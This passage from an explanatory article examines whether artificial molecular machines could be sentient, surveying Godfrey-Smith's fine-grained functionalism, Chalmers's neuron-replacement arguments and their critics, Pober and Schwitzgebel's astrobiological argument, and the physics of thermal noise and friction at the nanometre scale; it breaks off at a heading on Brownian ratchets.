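# Whether systems built from molecular machines could be sentient

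## The question and the ideas it depends on

Sentience is the capacity for felt experience, even experience as simple as a twinge of pain, thirst or the sight of a patch of colour. Humans are sentient, and most people think other mammals are too, but philosophers and biologists disagree about insects, worms and machines. The disagreement matters morally because many people hold that a being deserves moral consideration if and only if it is sentient.

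Most writing on sentient machines concerns digital computers made of silicon. A smaller debate concerns molecular machines, which are molecules or small assemblies of molecules whose parts move or react in a controlled way to do a task. This debate grew out of an argument about silicon machines that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith made in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016). He argued that the details of what living things do, down to the scale of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), matter more to the mind than philosophers usually suppose. A computer may learn and decide in broadly the same way as an animal, but the detailed processes are different. He concluded that there is therefore no reason to think a machine of metal and silicon could have experience like a human's.

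Tyler Brunet and Marta Halina (2020) replied in *Minds, machines, and molecules* that some machines already have these details. They argued that molecular machines share three features of living activity from Godfrey-Smith's account (its scale, context and randomness) and are therefore candidates for sentience. Their leading example is the Brownian computer. Its steps come from thermal noise, the random motion that heat gives to all matter, and a small supply of energy biases them forward.

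The reply does not exactly fit Godfrey-Smith's argument. Brunet and Halina describe him as holding that current AI will lack sentience altogether. He called that the strongest claim someone might make, and in 2016 he argued only that there is no reason to credit such systems with experience relevantly similar to ours. A system with all three features would also be only a "candidate" for sentience, because it could still lack something else that sentience requires.

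### Sentience, consciousness and subjective experience

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, avoids the word "sentience" because it causes confusion. Some researchers apply it to anything that senses and responds, while others reserve it for experience that feels good or bad. Seth uses "consciousness" instead and, following the philosopher Thomas Nagel, says an organism is conscious if there is something it is like to be that organism. The dispute about molecular machines is over whether they could have any felt experience. A dye that changes colour in acid responds to its surroundings, but nobody supposes that it feels anything, so responding is not enough. A sensation of plain grey would count, even if it were neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

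In 2016 Godfrey-Smith preferred the term "subjective experience" to "consciousness". Philosophers used to treat qualia, the felt qualities of mental states, as a separate problem from consciousness, by which they meant a sophisticated kind of thought with a feel of its own. Later writers merged the two, so that any creature that feels anything counts as conscious. Godfrey-Smith found this awkward for simple cases. He wrote that he could wonder whether damage feels like anything to a squid without thinking of this as wondering whether squid are conscious. He also had in mind primordial emotions, the physiologist Derek Denton's term for bodily feelings such as thirst, the need for salt or the lack of air, which may be the most basic states that feel like anything. His preference was about words, and in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) was content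 to treat consciousness and sentience as the same thing. The broad sense suits molecular systems, since whatever such a system felt would presumably be closer to a diffuse discomfort than to a train of thought.

Godfrey-Smith thinks sentience probably shades off gradually, with a grey area that could include earthworms and many insects. If he is right, there will be no yes-or-no answer to whether some systems are sentient, perhaps including molecular ones.

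### Roles, realisers and functional grain

Functionalism is the view that a system has mental states because of what its parts do and how they are connected, whatever they are made of. It relies on distinguishing a role (a pattern of causes and effects) from a realiser (the thing that fills the role in a particular case). The role of a kitchen timer is to be set by a cook and make a noise after the chosen number of minutes. A wound spring with a bell can fill that role, and so can a quartz chip with a buzzer. We wouldn't say that the chip merely imitates a timer.

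Functionalists define pain by its causal role. Roughly, damage to the body causes pain, which in turn causes flinching, distress and later avoidance. In humans, activity in nerve cells happens to fill this role. If physically quite different states could also fill it, pain is multiply realisable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives pain as the common example of this thesis.

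The two timers do the same thing only in broad outline. The spring ticks, gains a few seconds when the cook winds it tight, and weakens over years of use, while the chip has small errors of a different kind. Every system has coarse-grained functions, which a broad description captures, and fine-grained ones, which include timing, noise, wear and side effects. Whether two systems "have the same function" depends on how much detail the comparison includes.

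Godfrey-Smith applies this to a living system and a robot that both perceive, learn and make decisions. An animal and a robot might each learn to avoid a place where something damaged them. They have done broadly the same thing, and he grants that the robot really learned. But a nerve cell in the animal does not fire in the same way each time it meets the same stimulus. Use changes the cell, and further learning can build on those changes. Small molecules such as nitric oxide also spread through the tissue and affect the connections between nerve cells. Blood vessels and supporting cells release and absorb these molecules too. The robot's engineers want a processor that changes as little as possible when it runs a program, so the robot alters its responses only where they have provided for it. The two learners will differ in their reaction times, in how much their performance varies from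 one occasion to the next, and in what else happens while they learn.

Timing complicates the idea of a perfect functional copy. Godfrey-Smith regards it as ill-posed to ask how closely an artificial brain's timing must match the original's before it counts as doing the same thing. If one process lasts a millisecond longer, or two parallel processes slip slightly out of sync, the two systems are functionally similar to some degree. Speed also matters more here than it does for a word processor, where a faster machine is only a convenience. The philosopher Rosa Cao points out in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022) that the significance of many mental states depends on how fast they respond and whether they stay synchronized with other processes or with the surroundings.

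These points weaken the argument that an artificial system with exactly our functions would have to share our experiences, an idea behind thought experiments in which silicon parts replace neurons one by one. They don't establish that fine details matter to sentience, and Godfrey-Smith concedes that many of those details probably matter little. The right grain is still an open question.

Seth describes one way to investigate it by measurement. A coarse-grained description of a system is causally closed when interventions at that coarse level determine what happens there as fully as anything does, and interventions on smaller parts add nothing. Engineers design computers to have this property, which is why a programmer can ignore the transistors. Brains may lack it, partly or wholly. A clear finding that they do would be important, but it would concern what controls brain activity, and a conclusion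 about feeling would need a further argument.

### Three claims about material

People who ask whether a machine could be sentient often run together three claims about what minds are made of.

One view is that the material itself matters. Two systems could do all the same things, externally and internally, at every level of detail, and one might feel while the other felt nothing, because only one was made of the right material. The philosopher Ned Block comes close to this view. According to *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), a blog post that summarises one of his papers, Block distinguishes computational processes from the "subcomputational" biological realisers that underlie them, and he considers it a compelling possibility that consciousness requires those realisers. But he may not hold that the material itself matters, because one biological feature he has suggested might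 matter, as Godfrey-Smith reports, is the constant switching between electrical and chemical signals in nervous systems, which is an activity rather than a material.

A different view is that material matters because it determines what a system can do. Steel makes a good clock spring and lead a useless one only because of how each metal behaves when wound. Godfrey-Smith takes this position in *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation*. He argues that two systems that did exactly the same things, internally and externally, could not differ in consciousness, but that a brain and a computer never do exactly the same things, however the computer is programmed. Cao similarly argues that functions restrict what can realise them, and that brain functions do so severely because evolution has intertwined the brain's information processing with its metabolism, the network of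 energy-using reactions by which a living system builds and maintains itself. Mazviita Chirimuuta (2026), in *Evidencing Biological Naturalism*, objects to contrasting role with realiser at all. She argues that the two cannot be separated in living, conscious beings, and cites as evidence that processing that depends on its medium is more energy-efficient.

The last claim, usually called substrate independence, is that any material can support sentience if it is organised in the right way. Computational functionalists, who hold that the right computation is enough for consciousness, have an obvious reason to accept it, since one program can run on many kinds of hardware. But some materials may be impossible to organise in the right way, so Seth prefers to speak of substrate flexibility, the weaker claim that sentience can arise in several substantially different materials. Flexibility comes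 in degrees, and someone can accept some of it without believing that minds are computations.

"Biological naturalism", the view that sentience depends on biological properties of living systems and not on computation alone, is compatible with more than one of these claims, since a biological naturalist may care about the material itself or about what it does. The people who discuss the view also differ over how much biology it requires. Seth thinks only living systems can be conscious, though not necessarily all of them, and adds that life need not be carbon-based. In *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, Saad formulates, but does not endorse, a "biological requirement", which is roughly that, at least in our world, having experiences requires having biological states. Godfrey-Smith is more permissive and thinks an artificial system might not have to be alive or made of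 our materials, provided that it was physically much more like a nervous system than present computers are. A lifeless molecular machine therefore could not be conscious on Seth's view but might be on Godfrey-Smith's.

The claim that material matters because it determines function is still a form of functionalism, because what a system does is still the only reason to call it sentient or not. Godfrey-Smith describes his own position this way, and Brunet and Halina call it fine-grained functionalism, the view that sentience depends on functional details far below the level of perceiving, learning and deciding. Some philosophers would object that a view without multiple realisability should not be called functionalism. Cao answers that a functionalist and an identity theorist, who equates mental states with physical brain states, could agree on exactly which systems have minds but for different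 reasons, and her reasons are functional.

Cao acknowledges that a very fine-grained functionalism pushes towards biological chauvinism, the refusal to attribute minds to things built differently from us. If the description of what a brain does is detailed enough, only a brain will fit it. Block thinks such considerations lead away from functionalism altogether, though Godfrey-Smith suspects that his own position and Block's may not differ much.

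The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, divides biological naturalists into two groups. Some think that computers will never match conscious animals in broad-brush abilities, meaning those that show in behaviour or in coarse mechanisms such as long-term memory. Others think that computers could match all of these and still lack some necessary low-level process. He tentatively puts Godfrey-Smith in the first group, but Godfrey-Smith's 2016 paper reads more naturally as belonging to the second, since it allows that a robot can genuinely learn and perceive. If so, Godfrey-Smith faces a challenge from Schwitzgebel. Consciousness seems to be a psychological property that plays an important part in thought and action, so it would be strange for two creatures that learned, talked and planned equally well to differ in consciousness because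 of their fine-grained workings. Godfrey-Smith's partial answer is that fine-grained features such as change through use have cognitive importance of their own. This makes them relevant to learning, but it isn't enough to show that they are relevant to feeling.

Molecular machines are of special interest under only one of the three claims. If material does not matter, a computer made of molecules in water has no advantage over a silicon one that runs the same program. If the material itself matters, a molecular machine should be judged by its ingredients, and no discovery about how it works could change the verdict. But if material matters because of what it does, it makes sense to ask whether molecular machines do the relevant things, which is Brunet and Halina's question. Godfrey-Smith left room for this question in 2016, when he wrote that particular elements and molecules need not matter,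 and that anyone who realised living activity artificially would do so by a different path from that of familiar AI and robotics. In 2023 he extended the list of relevant things by emphasising nervous systems, which combine connections between cells with large-scale dynamic properties, the patterns of electrical activity that spread across a whole brain. A machine might have the right kind of molecular activity but lack anything like those patterns.

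### What counts as an artificial molecular system

An artificial molecular system is a set of molecules that people have designed or put together for a task. It works through the motions and reactions of those molecules and contains no living cells, though it may use kinds of molecules that cells also use. A computer made of DNA strands and enzymes in a test tube qualifies, because its designers organised it.

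Brain organoids, which are small pieces of neural tissue grown from stem cells, do not qualify. Neither do robots built out of living cells, or the networks of biological neurons connected to electronic inputs and outputs that Seth lists among the newer kinds of computing hardware. The cells in all of these already have a metabolism, along with its scale, watery surroundings and thermal noise, so these systems cannot test whether a designed machine could supply those features. Godfrey-Smith, who thinks that AI systems need new hardware, calls organoids "a different matter" and expects that they may pose practical problems quite soon, as may hybrids with enough neural tissue. A robot of living cells that included no neurons would have a metabolism but no nervous system, and Godfrey-Smith excludes plants and bacteria because they lack one.

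The line between artificial molecular systems and living things is not always clear. Suppose chemists assembled a droplet from purified molecules, and it then took in energy and raw materials and rebuilt itself. It would have started as an artificial molecular system but could now reasonably be called alive. Godfrey-Smith treats life as a cluster of activities with metabolism at one pole and reproduction at the other, and he sees no point in asking whether a system needs both to count as alive. On his account, it may not be worth arguing over whether such a droplet is alive.

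## Whether the material of a mind matters

The best-known argument that material does not matter rests on a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons with silicon chips, a few at a time. Zenon Pylyshyn described such a case in 1980, and the philosopher David Chalmers later built two detailed arguments on it. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), Chalmers uses them to defend the principle of organisational invariance, according to which any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation as a conscious system has the same experiences.

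Chalmers defines a functional organisation as a number of components, a set of possible states for each, and rules for how each component's next state depends on the earlier states of all the components and on outside inputs. The definition doesn't specify what the components are. A system has many such organisations, from coarse to fine, so he chooses one fine enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do. He thinks a neuron-by-neuron description is probably enough. He accepts that people can coherently imagine a silicon copy of a person that feels nothing, but he argues that the laws of nature rule out such a copy.

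### Fading and dancing qualia

The fading qualia argument starts from the assumption that the principle is false. On that assumption, a robot could have the same functional organisation as a person but feel nothing, because it has chips where the person has neurons. In the thought experiment, surgeons turn the person into a copy of the robot. They replace one neuron with a chip that takes in electrical and chemical signals, computes the neuron's response and converts it into electrical and chemical outputs. Next they replace a neighbouring neuron, and the two chips can exchange digital signals directly. They continue until no neurons are left, and also replace the glia (the brain's supporting cells) if these affect how the brain works.

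The argument depends on the premise that each chip has the same input-output function as the neuron it replaces. If that is true, neither the organisation nor the behaviour changes.

The person starts with vivid experiences, so if the robot has none, experience must either vanish at one step or fade over many. If it vanished at one step, replacing a single neuron, or just a few molecules in a finer version of the procedure, would eliminate a whole field of experience. Chalmers thinks this very unlikely, because no known fundamental law contains such a jump. If experience faded instead, someone halfway through the series, whom he calls Joe, could watch a basketball game and see the players' uniforms as pale pink. Joe would still say and believe that they were bright red, because his organisation is the same as the original person's. He would be rational and attentive, yet wrong about almost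 everything he feels. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that experience never faded, which would mean that the robot is conscious.

The philosopher John Searle imagined the halfway stage differently. In his version, the patient realises that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could produce this horror, since the remaining neurons are doing just what they did before and nobody thinks that the chips are producing the new thoughts. He adds that real patients who are blind but deny it have a damaged ability to form beliefs, whereas Joe, the subject of his own thought experiment, does not.

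Even if this argument succeeds, the robot might see blue where the person sees red. The dancing qualia argument is meant to rule that out. If the replacement happens in ten equal steps, at least one step must make a noticeable difference, because red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable changes to lead from one to the other. A silicon copy of the tenth of the brain that changes in that step could then be installed in the person's head as a backup, with a switch between the two circuits. Flipping the switch back and forth would change the person's experience of an apple from red to blue and back. But the rest of the brain would receive the same signals from either circuit, so the person would never pause or remark on the change. Chalmers considers this even harder to believe than Joe's case. The same switch could alternate between vivid and faint experience, so the argument also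 counts against the idea that the robot feels nothing.

Both arguments rely on the principle that rational people who are paying attention notice large changes in their own experience. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, argues that it would not be absurd for introspection to miss a real change in such a case. The principle is reasonable for ordinary people, whose brain activity also changes when their experience changes a great deal, giving introspection something to detect. The switch is designed to leave introspection nothing to detect, so our ordinary record of noticing changes is weak evidence about what would happen when someone flips it.

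If the arguments work, they apply to much more than silicon. Chalmers runs the fading case again with tiny people in place of the chips. He then has each person take over the work of several others until only one is left, who keeps written records of what every neuron would be doing. He accepts that this system would have experiences too. In his view, chemistry matters to experience only because it helps determine a system's organisation.

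### Whether a replacement can match a neuron

Godfrey-Smith rejects the premise that the chips preserve functional organisation, because he thinks functional similarity comes in degrees. In *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy* (2023), he argues that the first few chips might delay a response by a millisecond or shift a hand movement by a millimetre. The differences grow as the surgeons go on, and other people could eventually observe them, whether or not the patient noticed them. So experience could also change, in his words, "First a little, then a lot," and we have no reason to assume that it stays the same.

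Godfrey-Smith gives a reason why a millisecond might matter, drawing on the work of Bruno van Swinderen, who studies the brains of flies. In van Swinderen's picture, a neuron that fires slightly later acts as part of a different group of cells. Slow electrical rhythms across the brain affect when the neuron fires, and its firing affects the rhythms in turn. Godfrey-Smith says he would bet on this picture, though he admits that the details may be wrong.

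Cao's *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* adds several reasons why a chip would have trouble replacing a neuron. She argues that a neuron's internal changes should count among its outputs, and a chip that copied only the neuron's electrical pulses would leave them out. The neuron also may not be the right unit to replace. A single dendrite, one of the branches on which a neuron receives signals, can sometimes release signalling molecules nearby with little or no effect on the rest of the cell. ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy, also serves as a signal between cells in the brain. A chip that tried to compute all this chemistry would need enormous resources, since simulating one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond already takes a great deal of computation. Cao concludes that some simulations may be physically impossible in the time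 and space available, even if possible in theory.

As Cao herself points out, none of this contradicts Chalmers's principle that the same organisation brings the same experience. The principle leaves open how many materials can have that organisation. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that it is consistent with every possible conscious system having neurons, glia and the like. Chalmers made a similar point in 1995, writing that if silicon cannot do what neurons do, silicon systems are irrelevant to the principle.

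But a rougher version of the fading argument survives. Suppose Joe's chips are good but imperfect, so that he speaks a few milliseconds late and his hand is slightly less steady. He still says and believes that the uniforms are bright red. If his experience has faded to pale pink, he is still badly wrong about it, and the slight delay in his speech does not explain the error. A critic could reply that the small differences will eventually affect what Joe believes about his experience, so that he reports dim colours, or could accept that someone like Joe is possible. Godfrey-Smith's objection shows that the argument is not a proof, but it does not settle whether Joe's beliefs would change as his experience faded or remain wrong.

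### Noise and change through use

In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers answers the objection that a digital computer could never copy a brain because brain processes are continuous. Biological systems are noisy, so no process in the brain can depend on unlimited precision. If noise swamps everything beyond the tenth decimal place on some scale, a copy accurate to the twentieth is as precise as the brain itself could be. The copy may sometimes do something different from what the brain would have done, but the brain could have done what the copy did if its noise had been slightly different. Designers could also imitate the noise. Chalmers concludes that "a close approximation is as good as the real thing" for copying our cognitive capacities.

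He raised this passage in a discussion of replacement cases after a talk by Godfrey-Smith in 2023. Godfrey-Smith replied that neurons change through use, so the rules that a brain follows are always changing. Comparing one operation of a neuron with one operation of a chip leaves this out, because the effects build up over time.

Chips that replace neurons could each respond within a neuron's normal range and still add up to a delay that the original neurons would almost never produce. Suppose that a neuron's response time varies randomly by about 1 millisecond, and that its replacement is always half a millisecond late. Over a chain of 100 neurons, the random variations partly cancel, so the total typically varies by about 10 milliseconds (the square root of 100, times 1). Over a chain of 100 replacements, the delays add up to 50 milliseconds. A replacement therefore has to match the average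 and spread of the neuron's responses, and change both over time as the neuron would have done.

Chalmers could accept all of this. A neuron's plasticity (its tendency to change through use) is part of how its later states depend on its earlier ones, so it belongs in a full description of its functional organisation. A copy that included the rules of change, and was accurate far below the level of noise, would have a history that the brain could have had. Godfrey-Smith's rejoinder therefore works well against a chip that reproduces a neuron's behaviour as it was on the day of the surgery, but less well against a copy that learns and ages as the neuron would. The main objection to that copy is Cao's practical one, that tracking so much chemistry at full speed inside a skull may be impossible. Cao allows that plasticity might be unimportant if we only want to copy a person for a few hundred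 milliseconds, though she suspects that some self-modification matters even then.

### Block's objections

Ned Block objects that the argument begs the question even if the surgery works perfectly. The patient's unchanged behaviour doesn't show that experience is unchanged unless we already assume that experience depends on function, which is what the argument was supposed to establish. Block also doubts that chips could do everything neurons do. Neurons affect each other partly by releasing substances that spread slowly through the surrounding fluid, and some are joined by pores, called gap junctions, through which many kinds of molecule can pass. But he sets these doubts aside in the exchange that Godfrey-Smith quotes.

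This is a little unfair to Chalmers, who does offer a reason to think that experience would stay the same, namely that Joe's errors would otherwise be so strange. But this reason may not persuade someone who thinks that experience depends on biological material. They should expect people's beliefs about their experience to stop matching it when surgeons change the material and keep the beliefs fixed, so they would see Joe's errors as the predictable result of an odd operation. Godfrey-Smith more or less agrees with Block but prefers his own objection. He thinks that once we grant that the altered brain works in exactly the same way, we are under heavy pressure to say that it feels the same.

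Block suggested in 2025 that consciousness may need mechanisms below the level of computation, perhaps including the brain's switching between electrical and chemical signals. If so, a chip could carry out every computation that a neuron does and still lack something that consciousness requires. According to Pober and Schwitzgebel's 2026 paper *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, Block also argues that our only sufficient ground for thinking that a nonhuman is conscious is its similarity to humans at the right level of functional or biological detail.

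Human brains have both the computations and the biological mechanisms, so we cannot learn which is needed for consciousness by observing conscious humans. A molecular system that switched between chemical and electrical signals would resemble us in one respect that Block considers important, but differ in many others. His proposal gives a reason to look at such systems more closely than at chips, but so far it provides no way to determine how closely they must resemble us to be conscious.

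### The argument from life on other planets

Jeremy Pober and Eric Schwitzgebel agree with the critics that the replacement argument fails. They think fully matching a neuron's inputs and outputs "probably requires another biological neuron." But they still believe that very different materials can support consciousness, and they argue for this from three premises that don't involve replacing neurons.

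1. At least a thousand behaviourally sophisticated species exist at some time in the history of the observable universe.
2. These species differ substantially in what they are made of.
3. Among the species that differ in this way, some are conscious.

It follows that consciousness is possible in substantially different materials.

Pober and Schwitzgebel call a species behaviourally sophisticated if it is capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation. They define these abilities by behaviour alone, so the label does not presuppose consciousness. The observable universe contains about a trillion galaxies, and in one survey the median scientific estimate was more than one technological civilisation per galaxy over the galaxy's lifetime. Pober and Schwitzgebel assume only one per billion galaxies, or about a thousand in the observable universe. This rate is less than a billionth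 of the survey's median, though they acknowledge that some astrobiologists think our civilisation could be the only one.

For the second premise they rely on chemistry. They count two creatures as substantially different if the creatures are made of different inorganic molecules or different small organic building blocks, such as amino acids. Life on Earth builds its proteins from a standard set of twenty amino acids. Researchers have found thousands of alternative sets that do as well on certain measures, such as covering a wide range of molecular sizes, and they did not claim to have searched everywhere. Life elsewhere might also use a different liquid. In sulphuric acid, for example, silicon forms many more stable compounds than it does in water, so molecules with a carbon backbone might use silicon for some of their other parts. Life with a backbone of silicon is "almost certainly impossible",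 according to one study they cite.

The third premise is the most contentious. It comes from what Pober and Schwitzgebel call the Copernican principle of consciousness. In cosmology, the Copernican principle is the default assumption that we do not occupy a special place in the universe. Pober and Schwitzgebel likewise assume that we are not special among behaviourally sophisticated creatures in being conscious. If only 2 per cent of such species were conscious, we would be strikingly lucky to be one of them. If 20 per cent were conscious, we would be less lucky. They therefore suppose that at least 200 of the thousand species are conscious. All 200 could still share our biochemistry, but they consider this unlikely for two reasons. First, conscious and nonconscious species should differ in some important ability, and we have no reason to think that every species with a different chemistry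 would lack that ability. Second, we have no evidence that our chemistry is special among those that can support sophisticated life.

The appeal to luck is open to question. Any species that wonders how common consciousness is will find that it is conscious itself, even if it is the only one. Our own consciousness is therefore weak evidence, if it is evidence at all, that many other species have it. Pober and Schwitzgebel can reply that they infer nothing from our case and only assume that we are typical until someone shows otherwise. But that assumption depends on which group we are supposed to be typical of. They do not apply Copernican reasoning to the Earth's surface, because they accept that it is unusually good for life compared with most places nearby. A fine-grained functionalist may think that creatures with sophisticated behaviour are likewise the wrong group, and that we are typical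 only of creatures whose control systems have the sort of activity found in nervous systems.

A fine-grained functionalist can accept the third premise, so this dispute matters less than it seems to. An alien that lived in water and had a metabolism and a brain with fast electrical rhythms, but built its proteins from a different set of amino acids, would count as substantially different under Pober and Schwitzgebel's definition. Godfrey-Smith could still call it conscious, since he has never claimed that particular molecules are necessary. Pober and Schwitzgebel's argument is much more effective against someone who thinks consciousness requires our exact chemistry than against someone who thinks chemistry matters because of what it does.

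Pober and Schwitzgebel concede it is plausible that humanlike consciousness requires a humanlike functional architecture, and that only cells very much like our neurons can provide one. But they claim that consciousness of some kind, perhaps very unlike ours, can occur in other materials.

By this argument, an artificial molecular system need not be ruled out just because it uses molecules that our brains do not. But the species in the argument are all alive and evolved, so it gives no direct reason to think that a lifeless system could be conscious. It also applies only to things that behave in sophisticated ways, such as seeking goals or cooperating, and a few strands of DNA that calculate a square root in a test tube do neither. The two philosophers disagree about cases their argument does not cover. Pober would assume that a material cannot support consciousness until we have a reason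 to think it can, and he applies this to present computer chips. Schwitzgebel would remain open to any material that can support sufficiently sophisticated behaviour.

### Replacing neurons with molecular parts

Most of the practical objections to the replacement argument concern silicon. The surgeons could instead use wet molecular parts. Each part might be a tiny compartment of salty water enclosed by a membrane. Designed molecules in the membrane would let ions through and detect chemical signals, and others inside would make and release signals. The part would contain no living cell. Nobody has built anything close to this, but Chalmers's original chips were also imaginary.

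A chip has to calculate how thousands of molecules would interact. A molecular part would largely avoid this computation because its own molecules would interact. It would also avoid a worry raised by Godfrey-Smith, who distinguishes representing a process from realising it and thinks that a computer storing numbers that describe the brain's electrical rhythms only represents them. A molecular part would move real ions across a membrane, so it could take part in the rhythms. Small molecules such as nitric oxide could spread into it, and it could have pores like those that join some neurons. Block thought a chip might be unable to reproduce these features, among others.

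Noise would also be easier to reproduce, because the heat that jostles a neuron's molecules would jostle the part's molecules too, and designers would not need to add randomness. They would still have to get the amount right. Suppose a membrane has 100 channels, each open half the time and independent of the others. On average 50 are open, and the number typically varies by about 5, or 10 per cent of the average. With 10,000 channels the variation falls to about 1 per cent. A part with too few channels would be much noisier than the neuron it replaced, even at the same temperature.

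Change through use is harder to imitate. Neurons make new proteins, alter the strength of their connections and grow new ones, partly in response to their own activity. A compartment with a fixed stock of molecules could imitate some of this for a while by chemically modifying them. To keep it up for years, it would need a supply of energy and raw materials, and a way to make new parts and put them in the right places. It would then be very like a living cell. Pober and Schwitzgebel raised the same difficulty for chips. The more faithfully a part reproduces what a neuron does, the more likely it is to be a neuron, and the less its success would show about other materials.

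Chalmers allows for intermediate cases in which the inside of a neuron is replaced a few molecules at a time. For example, surgeons could keep a neuron alive but replace its ion channels with designed ones that have a different composition and open and close in nearly the same way. Godfrey-Smith's view suggests that a small change in what the channels do should make at most a small difference to experience, whatever they are made of. Someone who thinks the material itself matters could expect a larger difference. The surgery would not settle the disagreement, because both sides would expect the patient to report that everything felt normal.

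Molecular parts do not answer Block's charge of begging the question, because a patient with perfect molecular replacements would behave as before and we would still need an argument that the patient felt the same. Pober and Schwitzgebel likewise think it reasonable to doubt what people report about their experience partway through a replacement, and that doubt applies to molecular parts as much as to silicon ones. But a defender of biological mechanisms would have less to object to, since parts that kept the brain's mixture of chemical and electrical signals would keep the mechanism that Block suggested might matter. The parts could still lack a metabolism, which is a serious omission on some views of sentience.

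Complete success would also leave open whether molecular machines organised in other ways could be conscious. The final patient would have billions of molecular parts, connected in the pattern of a human brain and attached to a human body. If that patient were conscious, we would know that molecular parts can support experience when they are organised as a brain. We would not know whether a molecular computer in a test tube felt anything, because it would be made of the same kind of parts but lack almost all of that organisation.

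### The turnover of proteins

A neuron can last for most of a person's life, but it continually breaks down its proteins and makes new ones. This does not seem to stop people from having experiences, so it is very unlikely that experience depends on keeping the same individual molecules.

Chalmers notes that the positions and atomic make-up of molecules in the brain are almost certainly changing all the time, while their functions stay much the same. If experience depended on such details as well as on function, he argues, our experiences might be constantly changing without our ever noticing. He sees no principled reason why replacing neurons with silicon should affect experience when these natural changes do not.

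When a neuron replaces a worn-out protein, it normally makes another of the same type, with the same chemical structure and abilities. A silicon chip is a different type of part and does many things differently. Protein replacement therefore doesn't show whether a mind would survive having its neurons replaced with chips, just as replacing a house's bricks with identical ones doesn't show whether the house would survive having them replaced with ice.

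Turnover is some evidence against the most extreme forms of fine-grained functionalism. In a passage that Cao quotes, Chirimuuta observes that biological systems maintain their functions despite constant disturbances from inside and outside. She compares the functional pattern to the spiral of a tornado, which keeps its shape while the air moves through it. If our experience is as steady as it seems, it presumably does not depend much on details that change from one second to the next. The details that matter would have to be ones the neuron preserves, such as how many channels of a given type it has and how they respond. But the evidence that experience is steady comes from introspection and memory, which the dancing qualia case calls into question. A fine-grained functionalist could also accept that experience constantly varies in ways too small for anyone to notice.

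Natural turnover also differs from surgery because the neuron makes its own replacement proteins, using its own energy and genes. If sentience depends on this self-renewal, turnover is part of what makes a neuron suitable for sentience. Designed parts that someone else had to install and repair would lack self-renewal, even if they worked perfectly between repairs.

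## How matter behaves at the scale of living cells

Brunet and Halina look for three features of living activity in molecular machines: nanometre scale, watery surroundings and constant random motion. Godfrey-Smith's account of these features draws on the biophysicist Peter Hoffmann and the chemist Peter Moore. Hoffmann calls the combination a molecular storm. Godfrey-Smith describes water molecules hitting each larger molecule trillions of times a second, while the larger molecules vibrate and change shape without outside power.

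These conditions depend on more than small size. The parts of a modern transistor are only tens of nanometres across, but they are fixed in a solid, and engineers switch them with enough energy that heat seldom causes an error. In a cell, most parts are loose or flexible, and the energies that hold them in place are not much larger than the energy of the random motion.

### Thermal energy

Physicists measure the strength of thermal noise by kT, which is Boltzmann's constant (k) multiplied by the absolute temperature (T). At room temperature, kT is about 4.1 piconewton-nanometres. A piconewton-nanometre is the work that a force of one piconewton (a trillionth of a newton) does over one nanometre. A particle's random motion along any one direction has an average energy of half kT.

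The thermal energy, kT, determines how often heat carries a molecule over an energy barrier. The rate of crossing a barrier of height E is proportional to exp(−E/kT), so a molecule crosses a 10 kT barrier about 8,000 times less often than a 1 kT barrier. The weak bonds that keep a protein in shape have energies of a few kT each, so they constantly break and re-form. The strong bonds between the atoms of its chain typically take more than 100 kT to break, so heat reshapes the protein without destroying it.

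Other forms of energy also come in amounts of a few kT at this scale, so energy easily changes from one form to another. A nerve cell's membrane typically has a voltage of about 70 millivolts across it, and moving one sodium ion against that voltage takes about 11 piconewton-nanometres, or a little under 3 kT. Bending a flexible part of a protein can take a similar amount. Splitting one molecule of ATP inside a cell releases roughly 20 kT. An ion's movement can therefore change a protein's shape, the new shape can speed up a reaction, and the reaction can push another ion across the membrane. Heat never lifts a one-gram marble by a centimetre, because that would take about 24 million billion kT.

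Water also weakens the attraction between opposite charges, because its molecules turn in a way that partly cancels the electric field. Two opposite charges, each as large as an electron's and a nanometre apart, attract each other with an energy of about 56 kT in a vacuum but only about 0.7 kT in water. Heat can therefore separate charged parts in water that would stick together in a vacuum.

A car engine gets its power from the difference between a hot place and a cold one. Molecular motors can't work this way because, as *Photochemical Energy Conversion with Artificial Molecular Machines* explains, heat flows so quickly at the nanoscale that the whole device stays at the temperature of its surroundings. In cells, the energy usually comes from a chemical reaction instead.

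### Friction and inertia

A large object keeps moving after a push because it has inertia. Its motion follows Newton's law F = ma, where F is force, m is mass and a is acceleration. In a 2012 article on the ribosome, the assembly of molecules that makes a cell's proteins, Moore points out that molecules in a liquid follow a different rule at all but the shortest times, F = γv, where v is speed and γ measures the friction. A steady force produces a steady speed, and the motion stops almost as soon as the force does. The forum post *Analogies to Motors* quotes this passage at length.

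By a rough calculation, a ball-shaped protein with a radius of 3 nanometres loses most of its speed in water in about 3 trillionths of a second. This time is the protein's mass, about 1.5 × 10⁻²² kilograms, divided by its friction coefficient in water, about 5.7 × 10⁻¹¹ kilograms per second. Heat gives the protein a typical speed of 9 metres a second, but it travels only about 0.02 nanometres, much less than the width of an atom, before collisions change its course. Mass falls with the cube of a ball's radius and friction only with the radius, so a ball with a thousandth of the radius stops a million times sooner.

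A molecular motor therefore can't use a flywheel or build up momentum between steps. It also can't overpower the thermal forces around it. Moore puts the average thermal force on a ribosome at about 270 piconewtons, and says that the force-producing molecules in cells generate a tenth of that or less. According to *Using Catalysis to Drive Chemistry Away from Equilibrium*, the only way to get motion in a chosen direction is to bias the random motion already there.

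### How a Brownian ratchet works

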